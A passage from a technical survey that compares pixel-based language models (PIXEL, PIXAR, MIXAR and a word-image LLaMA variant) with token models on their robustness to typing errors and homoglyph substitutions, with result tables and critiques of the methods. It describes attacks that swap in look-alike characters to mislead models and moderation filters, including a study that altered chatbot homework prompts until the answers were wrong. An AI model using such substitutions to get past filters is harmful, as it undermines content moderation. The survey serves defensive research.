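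Training on altered text also makes PIXEL's 92% accuracy harder to interpret. Rust and colleagues attribute it to the visual similarity between the substitutes and the original letters. In another experiment, however, they fine-tuned PIXEL on text in a font that replaces every letter with a small picture of an object or animal, and its tagging accuracy was still 93.9%. Fine-tuning can evidently teach PIXEL to tag words even when the shapes look nothing like the letters it was pretrained on. The icon test was easier in one respect, because each letter always had the same icon, whereas a letter may have many confusable substitutes. Still, a good tagging score after training on altered text is weak evidence that the model recognizes look-alikes.

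Sentiment analysis depends more on word meaning, and the icon font lowered accuracy on that task from 89.6% to 72.9%. Even an ordinary serif font lowered it to 84.2%. Fine-tuning PIXEL on clean text and then testing it on confusable characters would be a more useful experiment for evaluating it as a defense.

The comparison also does not test BERT on cleaned text. The substitute characters come from the Unicode Consortium's own data, so the Consortium's cleaning procedure could reverse almost all of them. BERT would then probably score near the 97.2% it reaches on unaltered text, about five points above the level that PIXEL maintained.

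### Where the patches fall

PIXEL's renderer draws text continuously and cuts it every 16 pixels. The same word can therefore produce many different sets of patches, depending on the width of the text before it. For example, the most frequent patches include many slightly shifted versions of the word "the."

Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023), in *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models*, asked whether a tidier layout would make learning easier. They compared the continuous layout with three others:

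- "Words" starts each word on a new patch.
- "Mono" uses a font in which every character has the same width.
- "Bigrams" puts exactly two characters in each patch and pads the rest with white.

With bigrams, "growing" always becomes gr, ow, in and g, and shares its first two patches with "grow". Lotz and colleagues pretrained a small 22-million-parameter model with each layout. The table gives each model's average scores on parsing in several languages and on GLUE.

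| Layout | Parsing | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 76.2 | 71.0 |
| Words | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| Mono | 75.9 | 74.4 |
| Bigrams | 76.1 | 75.4 |

The layout made almost no difference to parsing, but on GLUE the bigram model gained 4.4 points and slightly outscored the original PIXEL (74.1), which is four times its size. The bigram model needed less than 48 hours of pretraining on eight A100 GPUs, compared with eight days for the original. A full-sized bigram model scored 78.0, two points below BERT. Padding makes the bigram sequences somewhat longer.

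Lotz and colleagues attribute the gain to repetition. A model can learn more about a patch that appears many times in training than about many near-copies that each appear once. In this respect the bigram model resembles one with a vocabulary, so it shares a weakness that they also observe in BERT. In both models, the vectors for rare words lie close together and carry less information about context.

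This could have two consequences for look-alikes, which the study did not test. A substitute with exactly the same glyph still produces a familiar patch, but a letter with an unusual accent produces a rare one, about which the model has learned little. The number of letters also matters more than before. Replacing one letter of "growing" changes a single patch, but deleting the r gives go, wi and ng, none of which matches the original patches. With the continuous layout, a substitute that is wider or narrower than the original shifts all the letters after it. PIXEL's pretraining included every possible shift, so the redundancy that Lotz and colleagues wanted to remove may have made it more tolerant of such changes.

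The model needs the same text layout in fine-tuning as in pretraining. When Lotz and colleagues pretrained the small model with bigrams, its GLUE score fell from 75.4 to 53.0 if they fine-tuned it with continuous text instead. When they pretrained it with continuous text and fine-tuned it with bigrams, the score fell from 71.0 to 61.1. Rust and colleagues had met a milder form of the problem when they switched to a different graphics library, which drew the text slightly differently. They advise using the original library whenever PIXEL has to work without further fine-tuning. A deployed pixel-based model therefore needs the same font, size and rendering software it was trained with, because changing the renderer can reduce performance as much as an attack can.

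### Pretraining on more scripts

PIXEL's pretraining text was almost entirely English. In *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025), Kesen, Lotz and colleagues trained PIXEL-M4 on equal amounts of English, Hindi, Ukrainian and Simplified Chinese, each written in a different script. PIXEL-M4 uses the bigram layout and was trained on the same total number of patches as PIXEL-bigrams, its English-only counterpart.

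PIXEL-M4 improved most at sorting sentences by topic. Its scores (macro F1) rose from 32.6 to 78.6 in Hindi, from 44.4 to 80.5 in Ukrainian and from 48.5 to 75.5 in Chinese, while English stayed about the same, at 83.9 against 84.3. Korean rose from 37.8 to 64.7, although its script was not in the pretraining data. Average scores for parsing and for finding names rose by two to three points. In all four of PIXEL-M4's pretraining languages, a BERT model pretrained on the language being tested still sorted topics better, scoring 89.5 in Chinese, for example.

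PIXEL-M4 was also pretrained on about ten times as much distinct text, because PIXEL-bigrams made ten passes over the same English data, and this could explain part of the gain. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by pretraining an English-only model and a four-language model on the same number of distinct patches. The four-language model still classified topics better in scripts that were in neither model's pretraining data.

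The same study then expanded to 16 languages and a model with 307 million parameters, under the name MPIXEL. Adding languages improved results on those languages and others in the same scripts, but brought no consistent further gain on unseen scripts. It also left less capacity for English. At the original size, the GLUE score fell from 78.7 for the English-only model to 73.3 for the 16-language one. The larger model scored 79.6, equal to multilingual BERT and just below the 80.8 of XLM-R, another multilingual model with subword tokens. A pixel-based model can now match an older subword model on clean English, though it took 307 million parameters against multilingual BERT's 179 million.

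One technical change in MPIXEL is directly relevant to homoglyph attacks. The earlier bigram renderer counts characters, so it can separate an accent from its letter. If an attacker writes "pây" with a plain a followed by a combining circumflex, the word has four characters, and strict pairing puts "pa" in one patch and the circumflex with the y in the next. If the attacker uses the single character â instead, the first patch contains "pâ". A person sees the same word both times, but the model receives different patches. A pixel-based model is meant to give strings that look the same the same representation, and the bigram layout loses part of that guarantee. An invisible character might cause the same problem if the renderer counts it as one of the two characters in a pair.

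MPIXEL's renderer instead pairs whole units, keeping each letter together with its accent. For Arabic and Hebrew it draws complete words, because cutting between letters can break the joined shapes. Where Unicode has a single code point for a letter and its mark, converting to it before rendering would also help the older models. Neither multilingual study measures robustness to altered text.

### When fine-tuning fails

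A robust model is of little use as a defense if it doesn't learn the task. Rust and colleagues mentioned that PIXEL failed to learn in some of their runs on inference and sentiment, and that small changes to the training settings usually helped. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the problem systematically.

They fine-tuned PIXEL and BERT on 24,000 examples from MNLI. They made ten runs with different random seeds at each of six learning rates, which set how far each update moves the model's weights. They counted a run as successful if, after ten epochs (passes through the data), its training loss was below 1.0 and its training accuracy was above 50%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The table shows accuracy on examples kept out of training, averaged over all ten runs.

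| Learning rate | PIXEL, successes | PIXEL, accuracy, % | BERT, successes | BERT, accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 10 | 35.6 | 10 of 10 | 67.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 of 10 | 54.5 | 10 of 10 | 75.4 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 of 10 | 59.6 | 10 of 10 | 76.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 of 10 | 61.5 | 10 of 10 | 77.0 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 of 10 | 61.4 | 10 of 10 | 77.0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 of 10 | 36.4 | 10 of 10 | 77.1 |

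BERT learned the task in every run, but PIXEL failed at both ends of the range of learning rates. At the upper end, raising the rate from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ reduced the number of successful runs from nine to zero. Even at PIXEL's best rate, one run in ten failed. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training did not reliably help. Chance also plays some part, since two seeds that had failed at 1 × 10⁻⁵ succeeded when Tang and colleagues ran them again.

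PIXEL also took longer to learn. In a separate comparison with longer training, three of ten PIXEL runs stayed near chance. The other seven reached their best version after a median of 21 epochs, compared with three for BERT on the same seeds. In one recorded run, PIXEL scored between 33% and 38% for ten epochs and then climbed to 62%, so someone who stopped training after ten would have concluded that it could not do the task.

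The ratio of seven to one overstates how much harder PIXEL is to train, because the two models were trained with different settings. PIXEL processed 128 examples before each update and BERT only 32, so PIXEL's 21 epochs amount to roughly 3,900 updates and BERT's three epochs to 2,250. PIXEL's learning rate was also half of BERT's. PIXEL still processed seven times as many examples, and that number largely determines how much computation training requires. The first experiment is a fairer measure of the delay, since both models used the same settings. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, BERT passed the threshold for success in its second epoch every time, while PIXEL's successful runs needed four to seven epochs.

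PIXEL also depends more than BERT on labelled data. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, Tang and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed and varied the number of distinct examples. With 2,000 examples, BERT reached 89.9% and PIXEL 65.9%. With 8,000, BERT reached 91.9% and PIXEL 77.9%. Rust and colleagues had used all 67,000 examples and found a difference of only three points. On a small dataset, PIXEL therefore performs worse relative to BERT than the 2022 benchmark results suggest.

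In ten PIXEL runs on 24,000 SST-2 examples, every run got more than 99.8% of its training examples right. On new examples, eight runs scored between 86% and 88%, but the other two reached only about 68%. A developer would need separate test data to identify the two bad runs, because training accuracy didn't distinguish them from the rest.

### Why PIXEL needs so much retraining

Tang and colleagues suspected that PIXEL's pretraining leaves the information a task needs in a form that is hard to use. To test this, they trained three versions of each model on SST-2, with one run per version. They trained the first from random weights. For the second, they froze the pretrained encoder and trained only a simple classifier on its output. For the third, they fine-tuned the whole model.

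| Version | BERT, accuracy, % | PIXEL, accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 78.8 | 54.0 |
| Frozen encoder | 86.1 | 66.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 92.3 | 85.9 |

Pretraining raised PIXEL's sentiment score by 32 points, comparing a random start with full fine-tuning. But with a frozen encoder, PIXEL scored only 66.7%, lower than a BERT with no pretraining, while BERT with a frozen encoder scored 86.1%. PIXEL thus gains most of its ability to analyze sentiment only when its encoder is fine-tuned.

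The pretraining loss may explain this result. BERT is trained to predict the missing word, and words that fit the same gaps often have related meanings. PIXEL is trained to reproduce the missing word's strokes, so much of what it learns is details of shape that a sentiment classifier doesn't need. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but can't prove it, because the two models differ in more than their loss.

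A further test suggests that the failed runs stem from the encoder. Tang and colleagues took two seeds that had repeatedly failed on MNLI and ran each five times from each of three starting points. One run in ten succeeded from the original PIXEL, compared with all ten from a PIXEL already fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases and nine from one fine-tuned on just 860 examples to sort Bible verses by topic. They had discarded the output layers from these earlier tasks, so the benefit must have come from changes inside the encoder. Fine-tuning briefly on another language task first may prevent failures with little extra training, though Tang and colleagues tried this only on seeds chosen because they had failed.

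### Typing errors

For their robustness test, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean text only, which avoids the main weakness of the 2022 experiment. They then added simulated typing errors to the test sentences at rates from 5% to 40%, probably measured as the share of words altered. At 40%, BERT's input became about 30% longer and PIXEL's about 1% shorter.

Measured against its own clean accuracy, PIXEL held up much better. At the 40% rate it lost 3.5% on SST-2, where BERT lost 20.4%. On MNLI the losses were 7.2% and 23.7%. The absolute accuracies are less flattering:

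| Typing errors | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, RoBERTa | SST-2, PIXEL | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, RoBERTa | MNLI, PIXEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 93.9 | 85.5 | 76.2 | 83.2 | 62.2 |
| 5% | 89.9 | 93.3 | 85.2 | 73.7 | 81.2 | 60.9 |
| 10% | 87.5 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 69.0 | 77.4 | 61.1 |
| 20% | 84.2 | 89.0 | 81.7 | 65.5 | 72.8 | 60.5 |
| 40% | 73.5 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 58.1 | 67.2 | 57.8 |

On SST-2, PIXEL trails BERT by 2.5 points at the 20% rate but leads by nine points at 40%. On MNLI, it never overtakes BERT, although the two are almost level at the highest rate. RoBERTa, a subword model with the same basic design as BERT but much more pretraining, stays ahead of PIXEL on both tasks at every rate. For ordinary typing errors, switching from BERT to RoBERTa would have helped more than switching to PIXEL.

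The smallest PIXEL model in the study retained 99% of its clean accuracy on MNLI, more than any other model, but that accuracy was only 36.4%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The full-sized PIXEL was robust even when only its accuracy above guessing is counted. It kept about 85% of that margin at the 40% rate, while BERT kept 58%. However, PIXEL's clean accuracy was too low for this robustness to help in most of these tests.

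Neither the bigram layout nor multilingual pretraining reduced the accuracy loss. A small bigram model lost 5% of its accuracy on SST-2 and 7% on MNLI, close to the original PIXEL, so the regrouping of letters after a deletion does not seem to do much harm. PIXEL-M4, which also uses the bigram layout, lost 9% and 12%. Its multilingual training is the more likely cause of the larger losses, but the evidence is weak because the comparison uses only one checkpoint of each model and the models differ in size.

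Results on typing errors should not be applied directly to homoglyphs. A typo replaces, adds, drops or moves ordinary keyboard characters. These are all in BERT's vocabulary, and it can often extract some information from the resulting word fragments, while the image given to PIXEL changes visibly. A look-alike from another script barely changes PIXEL's image, but BERT may receive only an unknown-token marker. PIXEL would therefore probably start to outperform an unprotected BERT at a much lower rate of homoglyphs than of typing errors. The 2022 tagging result also suggests this.

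PIXEL should have its largest lead over plain BERT on homoglyphs, but cleaning the text also works far better against them than against swapped letters. A table can be used to convert a Cyrillic а back to a Latin one, but not to determine whether "form" was meant to be "from". Neither Rust and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues separately tested substitute characters missing from such a table.

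## Pixel models that generate text

PIXEL can classify and tag text but can't generate it. Most current language models generate text by predicting the next token, adding it to the input and predicting again. Two pixel-based models, PIXAR and its successor MIXAR, work the same way but generate the next piece of text as an image. A third model, from 2025, takes images as input and produces ordinary tokens.

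### Why writing in pixels is hard

A token model computes a probability for each entry in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives "hat" 40%, "cat" 35% and "dog" 25%. It can still output "hat", correctly spelled, even though that word's probability is only 40%.

A pixel model has no list of words to pick from. PIXAR fills 128 pixels at each step, each black or white, so it has 2¹²⁸ possible pictures to choose from, almost none of which look like text. No model can list a probability for each one. PIXAR therefore treats the pixels as independent, given the model's internal state h:

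P(x | h) = Πⱼ P(xⱼ | h)

Under this assumption, the best the model can do in training is to learn, for each pixel j, how likely it is to contain ink:

P(xⱼ = 1 | h) = Σ P(w | h), summed over the continuations w that have ink at pixel j

At the end, the program draws every pixel whose probability is above 0.5. If all letters in the example have the same width, the letters "at" come out sharp because they occur in two of the three words, with a combined probability of 75%. For the first letter, no candidate reaches 50% alone, but any two together do. The program therefore draws ink only where at least two of h, c and d overlap, leaving a few strokes that don't form a letter. With ten equally likely and very different words, the patch would be almost blank.

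This averaging also blurs PIXEL's reconstructions, but the blur does no harm there because nobody needs to read them. A model that generates text uses its own output as input for the next step, so one blurred patch can spoil the patches after it.

OCR also has to convert the output back to text before other software can use it or a benchmark can score it, and this step adds errors.

### PIXAR and adversarial training

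In *PIXAR*, Tai, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a 12-layer Transformer to predict the next image patch from the patches before it. They used the same English text as PIXEL but drew it in a font designed for very low resolutions, on a strip eight pixels high. Each patch is 16 pixels wide and covers about three letters. Black-and-white images worked slightly better than colour ones, and predicting wider patches made the results worse. Training took about four days on 16 Nvidia V100 GPUs.

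After this first stage, much of the output was unreadable. The second stage added a discriminator, a copy of the model that learns to tell real patches from generated ones. The generator's new loss was

L = L_rec + λ · L_adv

where L_rec is the original pixel loss, L_adv is high when the discriminator recognizes a patch as generated, and λ balances the two. A smudge made of h, c and d is easy to recognize as fake, while a clean "hat" is not, even if the true word was "cat". The second loss therefore rewards the model for committing to one word. The discriminator has to see the preceding text as well. When Tai and colleagues showed it single patches without context, the generator collapsed into producing the same few patterns.

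The 113-million-parameter version was tested on two tasks. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage from a novel. In bAbI, as used here, it is given short statements such as "Mary went to the office" and has to identify where someone is. Two OCR programs read the output, and an answer counted as correct if either program returned the right word. "Readable" is the share of generated images that start with a recognizable English word.

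| | LAMBADA, % | Readable, % | bAbI, % | Readable, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXAR, first stage | 5.7 | 54.8 | 11.1 | 63.2 |
| PIXAR, both stages | 13.8 | 82.2 | 19.6 | 77.0 |
| GPT-2 | 17.1 | – | 26.8 | – |

Only 200 steps of adversarial training more than doubled PIXAR's LAMBADA score. PIXAR came fairly close to GPT-2, a 2019 token model of about the same size, but only on one-word answers. Tai and colleagues note that it still struggles to write long sentences. As a classifier, it averaged 74.2 on GLUE, about the same as PIXEL's 74.1.

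The homoglyph test replaces a given share of the letters in each prompt with random look-alikes from the Unicode Consortium's data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Letters replaced | LAMBADA, GPT-2 | LAMBADA, PIXAR | bAbI, GPT-2 | bAbI, PIXAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 13.8 | 26.8 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 9.1 | 21.6 | 11.4 |
| 5% | 7.1 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
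| 20% | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

PIXAR outperforms GPT-2 only when both are close to useless. At low replacement rates, it is more fragile than GPT-2. With one letter in a hundred replaced, PIXAR lost 34% of its LAMBADA accuracy, while GPT-2 lost 12%. This is strange because PIXAR receives look-alikes as similar shapes, and Tai and colleagues do not explain it. One cause may be that the text is only eight pixels high, so a small difference in shape is a large part of a letter.

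### MIXAR and larger patches

An eight-pixel strip is also too coarse for Chinese, Japanese or Korean, where many characters have more strokes than the strip has rows of pixels. *MIXAR* (Hu, Tai and colleagues, 2026) raised the basic patch to 32 × 32 pixels and trained two models, with 116 million and 477 million parameters, on web text in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

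The larger patches make prediction harder. MIXAR, like PIXAR, fills two squares per step, so it has to predict 2,048 pixels at once instead of 128. The extra detail has little value for English. After a short training run, a model of about 475 million parameters averaged 73.2 on GLUE with the small patches and 72.0 with the large ones.

Dense scripts remained difficult. In an earlier version of the paper, with differently trained models, Hu and colleagues compared the 116-million-parameter MIXAR with MGPT-2, a token model of similar size that they trained on the same text. At sorting sentences by topic, MIXAR averaged 86.4 in the five languages with Latin script, compared with 82.8 for MGPT-2. In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, MIXAR averaged 24.8 and MGPT-2 69.4. Chinese and Korean made up only about 4% of the training patches, but Japanese had as many as English, and MIXAR scored 31.9 in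 Japanese and 83.0 in English, so lack of data does not fully explain the gap. Hu and colleagues suspect that even 32 pixels are too few to preserve all the strokes.

### Reinforcement learning instead of a discriminator

The current version of MIXAR replaces the adversarial stage with reinforcement learning, using a method called GRPO. It works as follows:

1. The program takes a real text and cuts it off at the start of a word.
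2. The model draws the next three patches several times, giving a group of 8 or 16 attempts.
3. Each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ.
4. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
5. An update makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its first-stage version.

The appendix describes two kinds of reward. With small patches, a discriminator's judgment worked best. With the 32 × 32 patches, every reward based on a discriminator made the model worse, and comparing the drawing with the true next patch worked much better:

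r = 0.7 · (share of 8-pixel-wide columns that are entirely correct) + 0.3 · (share of correct pixels)

The first term gives nothing for a column that is half h and half c, so averaging doesn't pay. (The appendix's table of settings nevertheless lists a discriminator for both large-patch models, so it is not certain which reward the released ones used.)

GRPO has a second advantage. The first stage and the adversarial stage always give the model real text as context, but in use it has to continue from its own imperfect drawings. GRPO lets it practise on those. Hu and colleagues compared the options on a 113-million-parameter model with small patches:

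| Second stage | LAMBADA, % | bAbI, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| Adversarial | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| GRPO | 10.4 | 15.6 |

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the adversarial stage did not improve results on LAMBADA and worsened them on bAbI, although it had seemed to work very well for PIXAR. How the output was read may explain part of the difference. PIXAR's scores came from ordinary OCR programs, which often fail on noisy letters, while Hu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a large multimodal model that can probably still read noisy words. If so, some of PIXAR's gain came from more legible letters rather than better predictions.

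When Hu and colleagues showed this reader the whole bAbI prompt, it was capable enough to work out the answer from the question instead of transcribing the generated image, which inflated the scores of weak models. They now show it only the generated part for bAbI, and the generated part plus 16 patches of context for LAMBADA. About a quarter of the larger model's correct answers match the true image pixel for pixel, so only the rest depend on the reader.

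The renderer also cuts off the tails of some letters, which makes g identical to q and 0 identical to o. Hu and colleagues count these pairs as the same when they score answers. This rendering prevents an attacker from misleading the model by swapping 0 for o, but the model also can't tell the two apart when the difference matters, as in a password or a product code.

### MIXAR under homoglyph attack

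Hu and colleagues repeated the homoglyph test with both sizes of MIXAR, GPT-2 and MGPT-2. They replaced a share of the letters in each English prompt with homoglyphs and gave the token models the same altered text. The scores are accuracies in percent.

| Letters replaced | LAMBADA, GPT-2 | LAMBADA, MGPT-2 | LAMBADA, MIXAR 116M | LAMBADA, MIXAR 477M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 13.4 |
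| 1% | 30.0 | 24.6 | 9.0 | 12.6 |
| 5% | 19.0 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| 10% | 8.4 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 40% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

| Letters replaced | bAbI, GPT-2 | bAbI, MGPT-2 | bAbI, MIXAR 116M | bAbI, MIXAR 477M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 38.0 | 16.6 | 34.6 |
| 1% | 43.2 | 36.2 | 17.0 | 34.6 |
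| 5% | 35.8 | 24.2 | 15.0 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 23.0 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 18.6 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 4.2 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

With 10% of letters replaced, the MIXAR models retained between 54% and 83% of their accuracy on unaltered text, and the token models retained between 26% and 56%. The ranges overlap because of bAbI, where the larger MIXAR retained 54% and GPT-2 retained 56%. The difference was clear on LAMBADA, where the larger MIXAR retained 72% and GPT-2 retained 26%.

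The absolute scores are much less favourable to MIXAR. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 is far ahead until 10% of letters have changed. At that point the larger MIXAR leads by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. All the scores are multiples of 0.2, so the test probably used 500 passages per task, which would give each score a standard error of about 1.3 points. On bAbI, GPT-2 still leads at 10%. MIXAR has a clear lead only from 20% upwards, where no model gets more than about one answer in nine right.

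The smaller MIXAR scored only 16.6% on bAbI with clean text. The answers in the published examples are always one of six places, such as the kitchen or the garden, so random guessing would score about 17%. The model retained 80% of its score under attack, but it had shown hardly any ability to do the task on clean text.

### Fonts and baselines

Hu and colleagues used only look-alikes that MIXAR's two fonts can draw, as Tai and colleagues had done for PIXAR's single font. This is a reasonable way to test whether the model recognizes similar shapes, but an attacker has no reason to stay within that limit. When a font lacks a character, rendering software usually draws an empty box, so the model would receive a box where a person, whose device has more fonts, sees a letter. The restriction excludes this kind of failure from the test.

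More fonts would help, but complete coverage is hard to achieve. MIXAR's broader font, Go Noto Current, covers all 304 basic Cyrillic characters but only 11,928 of the 20,992 in the main block of Chinese characters.

The test is still nontrivial under this restriction. If the fonts drew every substitute exactly like its original, MIXAR's accuracy would stay flat, but the larger model lost two thirds of its LAMBADA accuracy at 30%. Many of the substitutes must therefore look different from the originals. The results do not separate identical substitutes from merely similar ones, so MIXAR's performance on each is unknown.

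The choice of baseline matters more. MGPT-2 is a fair match for the smaller MIXAR because it is about the same size and was trained on the same text, and it scored almost three times as high on clean LAMBADA passages. The larger MIXAR has nearly four times as many parameters as MGPT-2 but scored only half as high.

GPT-2's score also depends on the scoring method. The main results in *MIXAR* list it at 17.1% on LAMBADA, the figure from *PIXAR*, while the robustness table lists it at 32.6%. A MIXAR score of 13.4% looks competitive with the first number, but the second comes from the same test used for MIXAR.

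Neither study tested the token models on text whose look-alikes had been converted back to the original letters. That conversion should return GPT-2 to nearly 33% on LAMBADA at any attack rate, while MIXAR never exceeds 13.4%, even on unattacked text.

### Reading word images, writing tokens

The third model takes images as input but predicts ordinary text tokens instead of generating images. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, built it from a small version of LLaMA, an open-weight language model, by changing only the input. Their program draws each entry of a 32,001-token vocabulary as its own image, 50 pixels wide and 20 high, with short words in larger type and long ones in smaller type. A linear layer turns each image's 1,000 pixels into a vector of 768 numbers.

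The program draws the images once, before training, and stores them in a table, so looking one up is as fast as looking up an embedding. The linear layer has 768,000 weights, compared with 24.6 million for an ordinary embedding table with this vocabulary. Yang and colleagues trained this model and an ordinary LLaMA of the same design on PIXAR's training text, for five hours on one Nvidia A40 GPU.

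These LAMBADA results are perplexities, where lower is better. They can't be compared with PIXAR's or MIXAR's, which are the share of last words predicted correctly.

| Chance of replacing each character | Token model | Word-image model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 269 | 139 |
| 0.1 | 18,581 | 185 |
| 0.2 | 46,543 | 242 |
| 0.3 | 63,840 | 311 |
| 0.4 | 73,288 | 393 |
| 0.5 | 79,457 | 485 |

For the final row, the paper reports growth of 294 times for the token model and 3.49 times for the word-image model, but the first figure is the increase relative to the clean value and the second is the ratio to it. The token model's 79,457 is 295 times its clean value. The word-image model's 485 is 3.49 times its clean value of 139, which is an increase of 2.49 times. The inconsistency barely changes the comparison here.

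It matters more for SST-2, the film-review test. Yang and colleagues write that perplexity there rose "by a factor of 43" to 98,692 for the token model and "by 1.4 times" to 1,073 for the word-image model. They do not state the perplexities on clean text. If both figures are ratios, dividing gives about 2,300 for the token model and about 770 for the word-image model. If "1.4 times" means a rise of 140%, the word-image model started at about 450.

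Both values are poor. A perplexity of 770 means that predicting the next token is as uncertain as picking from 770 equally likely ones. The factor of 1.4 overstates the model's robustness, because it is small partly as a result of the model predicting these sentences badly to begin with.

The accuracy figures for SST-2 are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues give the drops, 0.3 for the word-image model and 0.6 for the token model, without units. If 0.6 is a fraction, the token model ended at 40% accuracy or lower, whether the drop is absolute or relative to its clean score. That is worse than guessing, which should score about 50% on a two-class test. If the unit is percentage points, both drops are negligible. The word-image model may have lost less accuracy, but the size of its advantage is unknown.

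### The tokenizer comes back

A more serious problem is that the model still needs a tokenizer to decide which piece of text goes into each image. If "pay" contains a Cyrillic а, the model would probably receive three images of single letters instead of one image of the word. Yang and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the altered text splits exactly as the clean text does. They mention this assumption as a limitation and leave the problem unsolved.

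In a real attack, the program would not have the clean text. If it could reconstruct the original words well enough to find the right boundaries, it could give those words to an ordinary model instead. The LAMBADA results therefore show that pictures of altered words produce vectors similar to those of the originals, but not that the whole system withstands an attack.

The assumption also makes the perplexities hard to compare. The word-image model can only predict tokens from its vocabulary, so its targets under attack were presumably the clean tokens. The token model's targets were presumably the altered characters, which no model could predict because a program had chosen them at random. This would explain why the token model's perplexity exceeded 32,001, the value for a model that gives every token the same probability. If so, much of the gap comes from the difference in targets.

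### Which output suits a defense

| | MIXAR, 477M | Word-image decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | one strip, cut every 64 pixels | one image per token |
| Needs a tokenizer | no | yes |
| Output | pixels | tokens |
| Needs a reader for the output | yes | no |
| Main training | 62 hours on four H200 GPUs | 5 hours on one A40 GPU |

MIXAR has the stronger evidence of robustness, since its test used the altered text as an attacker would send it. The word-image decoder is far more practical, because it can continue a text without OCR. Each word it writes is also fed back as a clean image, so smudges can't build up. MIXAR relies on a separate model to read its output, and that model has over 70 times as many parameters as the larger MIXAR model. An OCR program that needs less compute could replace it in practice, but would make more errors. Part of the gap in training time between MIXAR and the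 word-image decoder is due to a larger model and a longer run.

Pixel-based models resist look-alike characters because they read their input as pixels, so generating output as pixels adds no protection. A toxicity filter only has to produce a label, and even a chatbot or translator is no safer for rendering its answers as images. The 2021 translation model already used the better combination, taking a rendered sentence as input and producing subword tokens as output.

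That combination is harder for a model that continues its own text. In translation, the source and target are separate texts, so the image windows do not have to line up with the tokens. A model like GPT-2 learns to predict the next token at every position in the text it reads, so each prediction needs a piece of input that ends exactly where the target token begins. Yang and colleagues met this requirement by drawing one image per token, which made the input depend on a tokenizer again.

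## Large language models given characters or page images

The pixel-based models described so far and the token models in the same experiments are all small. Current chat models have trained on far more text, including text with odd characters, and they often recover the intended character from a look-alike without any visual defense. Researchers also give models images of text because a page image can take up fewer tokens than the text on it. Most of that work measures speed and accuracy rather than resistance to look-alikes.

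### What large models repair and what they miss

Large models cope well when the tokenizer breaks words into small pieces, which is one of the effects of swapping in a look-alike character. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports a test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with the text split into single characters. Qwen3-30B solved 91.4% of the problems, compared with 94.1% under normal tokenization, and Llama 3.1-70B solved 88.3%, compared with 93.6%. The test used ordinary characters, so it provides little evidence about how models handle unusual ones such as homoglyphs.

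*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* tested strange characters on ChatGPT and Gemini, with a few trials on Claude. The researchers wanted to discourage students from pasting homework into chatbots. One question asks for a proof that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational. The chatbots answered it correctly even after the researchers altered nearly every character, which made it hard for people to read. When the researchers deleted the word "rational", the chatbots filled it in and still answered the question. They evidently recognized a textbook question and did not need every character.

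The same habit misled the models when the altered question differed from the textbook version. In a well-known puzzle that starts with an 8-gallon jug of water, the researchers replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6, so that a person would read "6-gallon". Gemini solved the 8-gallon puzzle. In another question, they replaced the first 1 in the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … with a character that looks like a 7. ChatGPT said that some symbols had not displayed correctly, then solved the textbook version. Replacing every 1 in this way did less harm, because ChatGPT read the symbol as π and kept it as a common factor throughout the calculation.

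The researchers eventually got a wrong answer to each of their 69 questions. Per question, they needed an average of 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini, and changed about three characters. These figures don't measure how often look-alikes mislead the chatbots, because the researchers reworded questions, chose look-alikes that the chatbots had failed to recognize, and kept trying until an answer was wrong. They give no score for the reworded questions without look-alikes. The minimum number of altered characters was zero, so a chatbot apparently got at least one question wrong without any. The researchers name the products but not the model versions. Their study shows only that such failures occur, in a small sample of questions from one subject.

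The Chinese moderation benchmark by Wang and colleagues is much larger, with 176,916 pairs of original and altered inputs, and the 12 recent models tested on it also did worse on altered text. Substitutions from other scripts were hardest for models that received characters, so giving a model an image of the text may remove some of the difficulty, though it can also introduce reading errors.

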